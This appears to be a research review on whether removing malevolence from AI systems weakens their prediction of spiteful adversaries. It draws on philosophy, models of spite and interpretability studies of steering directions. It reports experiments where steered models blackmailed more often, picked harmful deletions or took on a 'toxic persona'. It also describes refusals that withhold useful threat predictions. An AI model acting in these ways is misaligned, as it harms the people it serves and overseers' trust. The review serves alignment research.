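# Whether removing malevolence from AI systems degrades their modeling of malicious adversaries

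## What counts as malevolence, and how representing it differs from wanting it

Malevolence is a disposition to value harm to others for its own sake. Developers have good reason to keep it out of AI systems. But many of these systems work against malevolent people, or software acting for them, when they defend networks, negotiate or screen messages for threats. Removing malevolence from a system might or might not damage its understanding of malevolent adversaries, and few studies have tested this directly.

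Suppose a developer has trained an assistant never to value cruelty, and a company's head of security asks it what a former database administrator will do next. He lost his job on Friday after a long quarrel with his manager, left humiliated, and can still log in remotely. If he wants money, he will probably copy the customer list. If he wants revenge, he may delete the backups, even though he would gain nothing and leave evidence that could lead to his arrest. The assistant's adversary model, meaning whatever it uses to predict what a hostile agent wants and will do, has to cover both the theft and the deletion.

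### Spite, sadism, vengefulness and extortion

*What is malevolence*, an essay on dark personality traits in people who might come to control powerful AI, uses "malevolence" more widely, for any "tendency to disvalue (or to fail to value) others' well-being". That would include a burglar who does not care about the householder. The narrower sense excludes him because he wants money, and a system can understand that motive without any malice of its own. An adversary who wants the victim's loss for its own sake is harder to model.

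Spite is the broadest of the motives that fall under the narrow sense. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) define it in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with AI systems that might cause suffering on a vast scale. They call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is "intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences". Because ill will under some conditions is enough, the definition covers a man who is kind to everyone except his former employer, and one who bears ill will only towards a particular group.

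Sadism concerns suffering more than thwarted preferences. Psychologists define it, in a formulation that *What is malevolence* quotes, as "the tendency to enjoy causing, or simply observing, others' suffering". Buckels and colleagues looked for it in an experiment that the Association for Psychological Science's *Everyday Sadists Take Pleasure In Others’ Pain* describes. Participants could blast an innocent opponent with white noise. Among those who scored high on some dark trait, only the sadists turned the noise up once they realised that the opponent would not fight back, and only they would spend extra time and energy for the chance to do it. Paying a cost to hurt someone, with nothing to gain, is about the clearest behavioural sign of an intrinsic motive that one could ask for. The attitude may not be very rare either. In a survey of more than 37,000 people, over 16% agreed that they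 "would like to make some people suffer", even if they had to suffer too. (Ticking a box is free, so this says little about how many would act.)

Vengefulness is spite towards those who, as the agent sees it, have wronged it or broken some norm. Macé and colleagues distinguish it from punishment used as a means to an end, such as deterring the next offence. The two can look identical from outside, but they lead to different predictions. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge research by Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, which reports that people in economic games retaliate even against partners they know they will never meet again, and that people fit a punishment to the original offence more than to its effect on future behaviour. A predictor that treated revenge as deterrence would predict that the administrator loses interest once he has left the company, because he has nobody there left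 to deter, and this evidence suggests that such predictions would often be wrong.

The distinction also makes "removing malevolence" less precise than it sounds. Developers will sometimes want an AI agent to punish a cheat. Macé and colleagues say that no one has yet developed good tests for telling spite from appropriate punishment, so an intervention could easily remove some of both.

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat of harm that the threatener would have no reason to cause if they could not make the demand. It need not involve malevolence. Suppose the administrator encrypts the backups and asks for a year's salary. If he would have left them alone if he had no way to send the demand, he is an extortionist and may be purely selfish. He is vengeful, and is also asking for money, if he would have wrecked them anyway. The head of security sees the same locked files in both cases, but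 paying is much less likely to end the trouble if he is vengeful.

### How a language model comes to have such traits, and how developers remove them

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. To continue an angry resignation letter well, it has to infer who would write it and why. *LLMs roleplay characters* describes this as creating a persona, a character with stable traits. An aligned model is a base model trained further to be a helpful, harmless assistant. For example, according to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on ranked responses to pull a model towards an assistant character, and after more adjustment that model became the first ChatGPT.

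The assistant persona does not replace everything the model learned before it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* treats personas as collections of correlated propensities latent in the model, and the assistant as roughly a recombination of existing personas. If so, the base model could write the vengeful administrator before anyone trained the assistant. How later training affects that character is an empirical question.

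A direction (or vector) is a line in the space of a model's internal activations along which the model encodes a concept, such as anger or politeness.

Malice could enter by several routes. Macé and colleagues point out that if training selects whichever agent scores highest relative to the rest, hurting a rival works as well as improving. An agent that imitates people who retaliate pointlessly may pick up the motive along with the behaviour. Spite can also pay because others give way to an agent that seems willing to bear the costs of a fight, and it can arise by accident when training generalises badly. Developers have five main means of removing it:

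- They can change the rewards, for instance by scoring agents on absolute rather than relative performance, so that harm to a rival earns nothing.
- They can filter the training data and take out hostile material before the model learns from it.
- In preference training, people or other models compare responses, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.
- Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has some knowledge or behaviour.
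- Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs, to change its behaviour.

Macé and colleagues recommend versions of the reward and data changes, but also consider the worry that less spiteful agents get worse deals from hostile ones. In their view, researchers still need to show that such changes do not make systems significantly less competitive.

### Whether predicting a motive requires having it

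A detective can work out where a murderer will strike next without wanting to kill anyone. People who think that knowledge and values are separable start from cases like this. Their view closely resembles theory-theory, a position in the philosophy of mind that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes alongside its main rival. Theory-theory holds that people predict one another using mostly tacit general rules. One such rule is roughly that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, will decide on that action, other things being equal. The administrator wants his manager to suffer and believes that missing backups would make that happen, so a predictor can use the rule to work out what he will decide without having to want anything.

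*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) provides some evidence that a language model's disposition can change greatly while its understanding of others stays intact. Berg and Lulla amplified the internal features for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy (the "Dark Triad") in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta. The model became far more exploitative, aggressive and callous in new scenarios, with an effect size of d = 10.62, which is enormous by the standards of psychology. Its cognitive empathy, the ability to tell what others think and feel, stayed intact. But the experiment added bad traits rather than removing them. The Dark Triad also omits sadism, the one trait for which Buckels and colleagues found an intrinsic motive to hurt, so the model may have been callous without being spiteful.

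The rival view is simulation theory, which Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each proposed in 1986 and Alvin Goldman later developed. It holds that the predictor stores few general rules about minds and uses its own mind as the model. To predict her opponent's next move, a chess player pretends to have the opponent's position and aims and runs her own decision-making on them "off-line", producing a pretend decision but no action. In Goldman's version, she then recognises what kind of state this has produced in her and attributes that state to her opponent.

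Simulation theorists say that people by default attribute their own mental states to others without adjustment. To avoid this egocentric error, people have to set aside their own preferences, which takes effort and often fails. An assistant that worked this way and had no desire for revenge would tend to predict that the administrator will update his CV rather than retaliate.

The most relevant human evidence comes from people who have difficulty feeling a particular emotion. Huntington's disease, among its other effects, damages the brain mechanism for disgust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that patients who have difficulty feeling disgust also have difficulty recognising it in other people's faces, although their perception and general knowledge about disgust are preserved. Simulation theory predicts this pattern. The same patients can still attribute disgust correctly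 from visual cues other than faces, so their impairment seems to have left them with another way to recognise it. An AI system that encounters its adversaries through logs and messages may never have depended on anything like recognising emotions from faces.

Daniel Dennett objected early on that simulation is really a form of theorizing. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind will imagine only what their knowledge of physics supplies. Heal and Goldman replied that this holds for bridges but not for a target that resembles the predictor, because the predictor's mind can run the same process as the target's. Their reply depends heavily on resemblance, and removing malevolence makes the assistant less like the administrator, though in only one respect. Once the assistant has the wish to ruin the manager as a pretend input, it can pick the backups as the target by ordinary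 means-end reasoning, which it does routinely. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a mind can adopt in pretence a desire it does not have.

Gregory Currie has argued that people can imagine believing almost anything, but that imagining a desire requires some real desire for it to draw on. He proposed this to explain imaginative resistance, the difficulty readers have with certain moral claims in fiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* surveys the topic. If Currie is right and his point carries over to machines, removing malevolent desires from an AI system would remove its ability to simulate them. Simulation theorists' stock example suggests otherwise. A person with no wish for a beer can imagine wanting one and work out which café to enter, though this person has presumably wanted beers before.

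Imaginative resistance also supports the simulation side less than one might expect. In a story by Brian Weatherson, a motorist named Craig shoots a couple whose argument in the fast lane is holding up traffic, and the narrator adds that Craig did the right thing. Readers easily follow the shooting and the reason for it, and resist only the claim that it was right. The head of security does not need the assistant to agree that deleting the backups would be right. Philosophers also disagree about whether readers can't imagine such things or won't, and a few deny that there is any distinctive phenomenon to explain.

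Adam Morton's *Empathy for the devil* (2011) makes probably the best case that decency limits understanding. Morton distinguishes knowing why someone acted from grasping how they could. A woman hesitates on a high diving board and then dives. Her beliefs and desires explain why she dived, but she also had strong motives to climb back down, so understanding how she could dive requires appreciating the fear she overcame. People who commit atrocities get past similar barriers. (In Morton's *On Evil*, evil occurs when such barriers break down.) Decent people are reluctant to imagine getting past them, so people who have done so seem alien. The distinction matters for forecasting because plenty of employees leave angry and do nothing, and their motive alone isn't enough to predict which of them will log back in.

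Morton also warns of "pseudo-empathy", a feeling of understanding that gets the person wrong. He imagines a prison visitor who makes sense of a habitually violent man by recalling his own rudeness to a taxi driver. But the visitor was rude only once and regretted it, while the man has no regrets about being a violent sort of person. Morton doubts that the comparison would help the visitor anticipate the man's actions, though he calls this "an intuition, a guess". His remedy is more encouraging for developers, because better analogies can come from quite innocent acts, such as a squeamish dog owner managing to clean up by pretending that the mess is cake. The two acts need to match in the kind of barrier and the way past it, and a person can imagine both without having a malevolent motive.

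As of its 2017 revision, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus that people both theorise about and simulate other minds, and the evidence does not settle how much each contributes. This is hard to apply to language models because a human simulator has one set of motives to reuse, while a model that has learned to write many characters might simulate a vengeful one without involving the assistant's values. That would require training to have left the model able to write that character well. Representing malevolence without wanting it therefore looks easier for language models than for people, but this is a conjecture about the models' internals, and only experiments on them can settle it.

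### Three ways an adversary model can fail

Suppose the administrator is likely to delete the backups, but the assistant's answer gives the head of security no reason to hurry. At least three different faults could have caused that answer.

The system may have lost the knowledge it needs to predict hostile behaviour. In that case, the assistant warns about the customer list, and perhaps about a job with a competitor, but never mentions sabotage. If the head of security asks why anyone would destroy files they could have sold, the assistant gives a thin or wrong explanation, such as an accident during a clean-up.

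With lowered probability, the assistant can describe revenge deletions accurately when asked, but it puts the chance of one in this case at 10% when the facts warrant 70%. The egocentric errors described by simulation theory would look like this. This fault may be the easiest to miss, because the answer mentions the right danger and sounds sensible even though the login stays open until Monday.

With a withheld answer, by contrast, the system makes the right prediction internally but refuses to state it or act on it. For example, the assistant says it can't speculate about a private individual's intentions, or suggests talking to human resources.

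Each fault calls for a different repair. A system that has lost knowledge has to relearn it, one that underestimates the likelihood of hostile acts needs better calibration, and one that withholds answers may need only clearer permission. A single reply often won't show which fault is present. Factual questions about past sabotage would reveal missing knowledge, and probability estimates across many cases with known outcomes would reveal bias. Refusals are harder to diagnose because they don't show whether the system could have predicted accurately. To find out, a tester has to get around the refusal by rephrasing the question or examining the model's internal activations.

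## What a predictor loses when it rules out spiteful opponents

Economists have a compact way to write down spite, and it shows that a system can represent the motive without having it. Suppose that a person's choices tend to maximise

U = own payoff + a × other's payoff

The weight a that someone puts on another person's payoff is zero if they are selfish and positive if they are altruistic and will give something up to benefit them. If a is negative, they count the other person's loss as a gain. Someone with a = −0.5 would pay up to 50 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar.

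An observer can work backwards from behaviour to a with Bayes' rule:

P(a | actions) ∝ P(actions | a) × P(a)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable the observer thought each value of a was before seeing anything. The term before it is how likely a person with that value would be to act as this one did. Both terms concern the person under observation, and neither includes the observer's own utility. A kind observer and a cruel one who start with the same prior and see the same actions should therefore reach the same conclusion. Their own values matter only when they decide how to respond.

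Those values could still affect the predictions through the prior. The egocentric error that simulation theorists describe amounts to a prior that peaks at the observer's own a. The formula also shows only how someone could build a predictor. A language model has no explicit table of weights, so the algebra doesn't guarantee that training can change the model's own a without changing its estimates of other people's.

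### Estimating spite from behaviour

Levine's *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998) estimates how *a* varies across people, mostly from the ultimatum game. One player demands a share of $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the demand, which leaves both with nothing. A selfish responder would accept any demand that leaves them something. Levine took 130 demands from the last round of an experiment that Roth and colleagues ran in four countries, and grouped them as about $5, $6 or $7. Responders accepted every $5 demand but only 82% of the $6 demands and 65% of the $7 ones. Someone who rejects a $7 demand gives up $3 to deprive the proposer of $7, which makes sense if their weight on the proposer's money is below −3/7.

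A fixed weight for each person doesn't fit the data, though. Proposers and responders come from the same population, and to explain the rejections the middle group of players would need a weight of −3/7. Players that spiteful would rather demand $7 (worth $3.71 to them, allowing for rejections) than $6 (worth $3.43), yet $6 is what this group demanded. Levine therefore lets the weight depend on the opponent. It becomes

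(own a + λ × opponent's a) / (1 + λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the opponent's character matters. Since players can't see each other's a, they infer it from the demand. A $7 demand suggests a spiteful proposer, so even a fairly mild responder may reject it.

Levine carries forward a version in which λ is 0.45 and the population is 20% spiteful players with a = −0.9, 52% with a = −0.22 and 28% altruists with a = 0.29. The spiteful group's a could be anywhere from −1 to −0.73, and Levine chose −0.9 "somewhat arbitrarily" from the middle of the workable range.

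The altruists' 0.29 came from the last move of a second experiment, the centipede game, in which two players take turns either grabbing most of a growing pot or passing. Levine then tested the model on the earlier moves without changing any of its numbers. On average, players' moves cost them about 1.5 cents a game compared with the best choice under this model, against 14.5 cents under a model that assumes everyone is selfish. Spite is important to this result because so many opponents passed that a selfish player would have made more money by passing too. Grabbing early therefore makes sense mainly for someone who dislikes enriching the other player.

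These figures describe a population, while a defender usually faces one opponent and has a handful of observations. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), studied that harder problem. Twenty adults watched short videos of two agents in a maze that contained a flower and a tree. The small agent wanted to reach one of the two. The large agent, which could push boulders and the small agent around, might want an object for itself, or might want to help or hinder the small one. The researchers gave a large agent with a social goal the reward

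ρ × small agent's expected reward − cost of own action

This is the same as the spite formula, except that it uses the letter ρ. An agent helps when ρ is positive and hinders when ρ is negative. In their model, agents choose the actions that best serve their goals, with occasional slips. The model uses Bayes' rule to infer which of the four goals an agent has.

In one video the large agent crosses both objects, so it could want either, and then moves into the small agent's path. The viewers and the inverse-planning model both treated this as strong evidence of hindering. Across 96 clips, the model's probabilities for hindering correlated with the viewers' judgments at r = 0.81. Another model, which used only visual cues such as distances and movements, reached 0.66 and often failed to distinguish hindering from helping, because a push can be either, depending on where the small agent wants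 to go. After the full videos, the inverse-planning model and the viewers favoured the same goal in 23 of 24 scenarios. These results measure agreement with human judgment, which could be wrong about real opponents. The model also treated the four goals as equally likely, which made hindering easier to infer by giving it a prior of 25%.

### One attack, four priors

Suppose two companies rent space on the same server, and an AI system manages one company's share. Each week the neighbour can overload the server. If it does, the neighbour loses 10, because its own work stops too, and the company loses 60. If a is the weight the neighbour puts on the company's payoff relative to its own, a deliberate overload is worth −10 − 60a to the neighbour, which is positive only if a is below −1/6.

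The system considers two types of opponent it may be facing. A spiteful neighbour overloads the server in 95% of weeks, while a selfish one does so only by mistake, in 2% of weeks. Reserve capacity costs 12 a week and prevents the company's loss of 60, so it is worth buying when the chance of an overload is above 12/60, or 20%.

With a 5% prior on spite, the system expects an overload with a probability of just under 7% and sensibly buys nothing. Then the server goes down. A spiteful neighbour was 47.5 times as likely as a selfish one to cause this, so the belief in spite rises to

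(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 71%

The chance of another overload next week is now 68%, and the system buys the reserve capacity. Other priors give quite different results:

| Prior on spite | Belief after one overload | Belief after two | Overloads before the system buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92% | 99.8% | 0 |
| 5% | 71% | 99% | 1 |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 69% | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | never buys |

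With a prior of 0.1%, the first overload leaves the forecast for the next week at only 6%, so the company is still unprotected when a second one hits. If the neighbour is spiteful, the company loses a further 60 because of the low prior, a loss the system could have avoided for 12. Whether preference training pushes language models towards priors this low has to be measured.

If the system gives a spiteful neighbour a prior probability of zero, the numerator in Bayes' rule stays zero whatever happens. The probability that a selfish neighbour would cause ten overloads in ten weeks is about 1 in 10^17, yet after ten such weeks the system still puts the next week's risk at 2%. It would pay at most 1.2 a week for protection against an expected loss of 57.

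Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) prove in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* that a predictor's predictions eventually become correct if the opponent's true type is fixed and on the predictor's list, and every type on the list has a prior above zero. The defender in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) likewise gives every model of the adversary some positive probability. If the true type is missing from the list, the predictor can stay wrong permanently. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, an agent has to match a player who alternates left, right, left, right. The only type on the agent's list alternates right, left, right, left, so the agent picks the wrong side every time while still expecting to succeed.

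Lowering the probability a system assigns to spite is much less serious than removing its knowledge of spite, as long as the system gets more than one chance. But it often gets only one. If an administrator deletes the backups on Saturday, for example, the system has no second observation to learn from.

Even in a long game, a poor prior can reduce a predictor's payoffs after the predictor has corrected it. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, tested a type-based algorithm in 78 repeated two-player games. The algorithm's list of ten types always included the true one, and it often identified that type within 3 to 5 rounds. The prior still affected long-run payoffs, because different opening moves led to different sequences of play.

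Some evidence suggests that a predictor loses little by nearly ruling out some types. In these experiments, Albrecht and colleagues tested a prior that gave a random half of the types a probability of 0.0001 each, and found no consistent difference between its results and those of a uniform prior. But payoffs in these games ranged only from 1 to 4 a round, so playing badly in the early rounds did little harm. On the shared server, by contrast, one unprotected overload lowers the payoff five times as much as the safeguard does.

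### Error, noise or hidden gain

The zero-prior system above is unusually rigid because it also can't revise its 2% accident rate. A more flexible system would attribute the overloads to some other cause and respond to that cause.

The system might attribute the overloads to error. Suppose it holds its 2% estimate of the accident rate about as firmly as if it had watched the neighbour for 50 weeks and seen one accident. If the neighbour then overloads the server every week, the estimate passes 20% after twelve overloads, and the system buys the reserve capacity. That is eleven overloads (a loss of 660) later than the system with a 5% prior on spite. It also believes that the neighbour is incompetent. The natural response is to send a polite report describing the damage and how to avoid it, from which a spiteful neighbour would learn that the overloads are working.

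The predictor could also treat spiteful behaviour as noise. Many models of choice make an action's probability proportional to exp(β × its value), so a high β describes someone who nearly always picks the best action and β = 0 describes someone who acts at random. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, examined what happens to β when the model doesn't include the person's true motive. Their robot arm was learning how to move a cup, and could consider only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A simulated demonstrator instead kept the cup away from a person's body. The robot spread its belief almost evenly over the motives it knew and settled on the lowest values of β.

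At β = 0 an action carries no information about motives, so the robot keeps its prior and in effect ignores the action. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might reasonably discard corrections it can't explain. That is fine when someone nudges a robot arm, but a security system that did the same would discard evidence of an attack. It would also predict the next overload at a random time, whereas a spiteful neighbour would prefer the company's busiest day.

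Hidden gain is the most tempting of the three explanations because it can fit the neighbour's behaviour perfectly. Perhaps the neighbour runs a lucrative job that happens to overload the server. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two different reward functions can produce exactly the same optimal behaviour, in which case observing that behaviour cannot distinguish them. (Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's objectives from its actions.) The system may therefore forecast next week's behaviour very well, but its explanation causes problems when somebody acts on it.

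Suppose that the neighbour's a is −0.9, so each overload is worth 44 to it, and that the system infers a hidden gain of 20. The landlord, on the system's advice, adds a surcharge of 15 per overload. A neighbour with a gain of 20 and a cost of 10 would stop. The spiteful one is still 29 ahead and carries on. If the company then grows until an overload costs it 120, the hidden-gain explanation predicts no change, but the value of an attack to the spiteful neighbour rises from 44 to 98 before the surcharge. Reserve capacity has the opposite pattern. Once the neighbour knows about it, a spiteful neighbour has no reason to attack, while one with a profitable job will keep running it. (Paying the neighbour to stop is a separate problem, because it may reward extortion.)

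*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that this difficulty is general. None of the standard models of how people choose guarantees that a reward inferred in one environment will yield the right optimal behaviour after the environment's dynamics change, even if the observer's model is correct.

They also work out how wrong that model can be before the inference fails. A model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no error. The noisy-choice model tolerates more, and correctly identifies the best actions for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. A neighbour who harms its own business in 95% of weeks falls far short of that condition if the observer assumes it cares only about its business.

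Many smaller mistakes are harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a demonstrator whose randomness differs from what the learner assumed, and shows that the demonstrator's resulting shortfall grows at most with the square of the mismatch. But that result holds only if the learner considers some reward close to the true one, and a = 0 is not close to a = −0.9. Extra parameters can't always make up for a wrong model either. In a simulated driving task, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) fitted added rewards, randomness and discounting to a driver with limited attention, and no combination captured the behaviour. That study concerns attention rather than malice, but the same could happen when a model leaves out a motive.

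A predictor can sometimes detect that its list of motives is incomplete without identifying what is missing. Bobu and colleagues propose that a robot should flag the problem when β is low under every motive on its list, and Albrecht and colleagues give a statistical test that an agent can run on its assumed opponent types during the interaction. Because these checks detect poor fit, they would probably catch the neighbour who overloads the server ten weeks running when the system expects 2%. They would miss the error if the system explained every overload by a hidden gain, since that explanation would fit the behaviour. Bobu and colleagues also concede that a missing motive can look like slight noise.

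### When the prior is too high

The system wastes 10.8 a week if it guards against a neighbour who is only selfish (the price of the reserve capacity minus the accidental losses it prevents), and 45 a week if it fails to guard against a spiteful one. In this example, it should therefore buy protection once it thinks the probability of spite is above about 19%.

A prior of 20%, the share of strongly spiteful players in Levine's fit, is just high enough that a system would buy protection against every new neighbour before anything had gone wrong. After a single accident, it would be 92% sure that the neighbour was malicious. Even a 5% prior can be far too high. If only one neighbour in a thousand is spiteful, over 95% of first overloads are accidents, but a system with a 5% prior will rate the neighbour as 71% likely to be malicious after each one.

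If the system responds only by buying spare capacity, mistaking an accident for spite does little harm. Retaliation is riskier, because a company that retaliates over an accident could easily convince an innocent neighbour that it is spiteful. With Levine's λ of 0.45, even an altruist puts a weight of about −0.08 on the payoff of someone they are sure is spiteful.

Levine's fit is a poor source for such a prior. Taken literally, it puts 72% of people below −1/6, which would mean that most neighbours overload the server on purpose. Levine also reports a one-shot, four-player experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which very few players took the opportunity to be spiteful. Rejecting an ungenerous demand in the ultimatum game may be largely retaliation, and is probably weak evidence of how often people attack neighbours who have done nothing to them. A defender would do better to start from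 how often overloads on shared servers turn out to be deliberate.

An observer with a good prior can still mistake an accident for an attack if it is wrong about what the other party could have done. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. Similarly, a system that assumes the neighbour knew an easy way to avoid the overload will mistake the accident for a deliberate act.

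In simulations, Freedman and colleagues found that the worst mistakes of this kind led the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wanted. But the median loss was zero for every class of mistake they tested, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change its actions.

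## Whether a model's own malice and its picture of others' malice share the same internal machinery

The spite formula separates the observer's own motives from its estimates of other people's, but a language model may use a single internal pattern for both its own hostility and that of others. If so, suppressing that pattern to make the assistant kinder would also change its predictions about the vengeful administrator.

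### How researchers find a direction and test it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect activations from text that shows the trait and text that doesn't, and subtract the averages:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

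Chen, Arditi and colleagues used this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025) to find directions for character traits such as evil and sycophancy. The model answers the same questions under an instruction to be evil and an instruction to be harmless. A second model grades the answers, and the researchers keep only those that are coherent and clearly follow the instruction.

The difference could still reflect something incidental, such as more swearing in the evil answers. Researchers therefore test the direction by steering. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, change the activations at one layer while the model writes:

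new activation = old activation + c × (typical activation size at that layer) × v / |v|

A positive c strengthens the trait and a negative c weakens it. If steering makes answers to neutral questions more evil, and a random direction of the same size does not, the steering direction probably helps produce the trait.

The same geometry shows when erasing one direction would damage another. Suppose a developer erases a direction u, and the model uses a direction w for something else (both of length 1). Erasing u removes the part of each activation h that lies along u, which changes the reading along w by

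−(h·u)(u·w)

The factor u·w is the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal). If h·u is 10, erasing u shifts the reading along w by 7 when the similarity is 0.7, but by only 0.5 when it is 0.05. So the effect of erasing the direction for the model's own hostility depends heavily on how close it lies to the directions the model uses for other people's hostility.

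### Separate directions for the speaker and the other party

The best evidence that a model's own malice and its picture of others' malice use separate machinery comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, the AI company where they work. For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions.

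These directions affect what the model does. In one test, the model repeatedly chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, as in chess. Steering with the "hostile" direction on the words that described an activity lowered that activity's rating by 303 points on average. In another test, steering an earlier snapshot of the model towards "desperate" made it resort to blackmail more often.

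Sofroniew and colleagues then used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant in which they set each speaker's emotion separately. The direction for the human's anger on the human's turn was very similar to the direction for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turn. But the directions for the current speaker's emotions were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker's. The pattern held when they replaced the human and the assistant with two generic characters. The model therefore seems to have one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another for the other party, and to reuse both sets across characters, with no special direction for the assistant's own anger.

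The directions from the stories lay closer to the present-speaker set. This suggests that erasing a story-derived hostility direction would damage the model's writing of hostile characters more than its reading of a hostile person it is talking to. The inference is tentative because it rests only on the angles between directions.

First, the "present speaker" is whoever wrote the turn the model is processing. When the model reads an attacker's message, the attacker is the present speaker, so erasing the direction at every token could also weaken the model's reading of that message. A developer could reduce this risk by erasing the direction only on the assistant's turns.

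The second is that a security system often has to predict someone who isn't in the conversation. The head of security describes the administrator, who never writes to the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues tested 16 passages in which two people feel different emotions. When the text later referred back to one of them, the direction for that person's emotion became active again. These appear to be the same story-derived directions. This suggests shared machinery for an absent adversary, even though the study's dialogue results suggest separate machinery.

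Emotions are also an imperfect substitute for malice, because an administrator who has planned his revenge for weeks may be calm when he logs in. Sofroniew and colleagues found a representation for characters who hide an emotion, for instance by staying outwardly calm when one would expect anger. But they did not find a direction that reliably tracks a character's emotions throughout a text. A model would presumably need one to represent a lasting grudge, although it may instead look back at earlier text when it needs the information.

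Pain shows a similar split between self and other. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted a pain direction from 25 open-weight models and measured it in 420 short conversations. They standardised the readings within each model, so that 0 is the average over all conversations. The reading averaged +0.43 when the user mistreated the model, for example by insulting it, −0.60 when the user was suffering, and −0.35 in neutral conversations. In all 25 models, it was higher when the model was mistreated than when the user was suffering. Readings on the directions for fear and negative emotion were instead higher when the user was suffering.

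Differences in wording don't fully explain this. When the researchers rewrote insults so that users insulted themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"), the pain reading's rise above neutral conversations fell by about half. However, they took the readings just before the model's reply, when the model was about to become the speaker. They acknowledge that the test can't distinguish the model's own pain from the current speaker's, so the result may reflect the same speaker/other split that Sofroniew and colleagues found. The separation is also incomplete, because the pain direction still distinguished third-person descriptions of pain from other sentences, though it responded to them more weakly than to first-person ones.

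In one of the pain experiments, harmful choices also changed without any measured loss of knowledge. Tagliabue and colleagues steered a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards pain and told it to choose between a harmful deletion and a harmless one. It picked the harmful deletion 94% of the time. It answered 69% of factual questions correctly, against 68.5% without steering. The researchers think the steering mainly disrupted the model's usual avoidance of harm, although choosing harm for no benefit looks like spite. Like Berg and Lulla's Dark Triad experiment, this one added something bad rather than removing it.

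### Directions that fictional villains and misbehaving assistants share

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. If developers fine-tune a model on insecure code or bad medical advice, it may start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few active components, or latents, from a dictionary of 2.1 million.

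Wang and colleagues looked for latents that became more active after fine-tuning on bad examples, and steered with the 1,000 most promising. A "toxic persona" latent controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In ordinary text, the latent was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters.

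So a direction that the model uses when it processes a villain's lines also makes it behave like a villain. This is strong evidence that writing a villain and behaving like one share machinery, but it doesn't show that a model needs the direction to understand villains. When the model processes a quotation, it has to work out what that character will say next, so the villain is the present speaker. The result is much weaker evidence about how the model predicts someone else, and it is compatible with the split that Sofroniew and colleagues found.

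Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied something closer to predicting an adversary. They used OLMo-3-7B, which has published checkpoints from throughout its training. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, they described a character called Alex who means to cause harm, and asked what he would do if, say, he found his neighbour's wallet. The model's continuation is in effect a third-person forecast about a malicious agent. An "evil" direction extracted from these continuations also made the chat model's own answers more evil. Even a direction extracted 0.22% of the way through the base model's training, long before any assistant training, had this effect.

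Adding the direction also changed the model's predictions of what a character would do. On a scale from 0 to 100 for evil, these continuations scored 1.5 without steering and about 11 points more with it, though the effect varied a lot between answers. If subtracting the direction has the opposite effect, the model would expect less hostility from other people, which is the lowered-probability fault. Testing this would require subtracting the direction while the model predicts characters whom the text describes as malicious, because a score of 1.5 has almost no room to fall.

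The link between a model's own malice and its picture of others' malice may also depend on the model. In Apertus-8B, "evil" directions taken from most of pretraining had almost no effect on the later chat version.

"Evil" also covers more than malevolence. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil text behind their direction into four kinds: harm as a means to something else, sadism, harm in the name of an ideal, and attacks on people who have threatened one's self-image. The last kind is the closest to what the humiliated administrator might do, and it was rare. Subtracting this direction could therefore weaken the model's grasp of ordinary ruthlessness while leaving vengefulness mostly unchanged.

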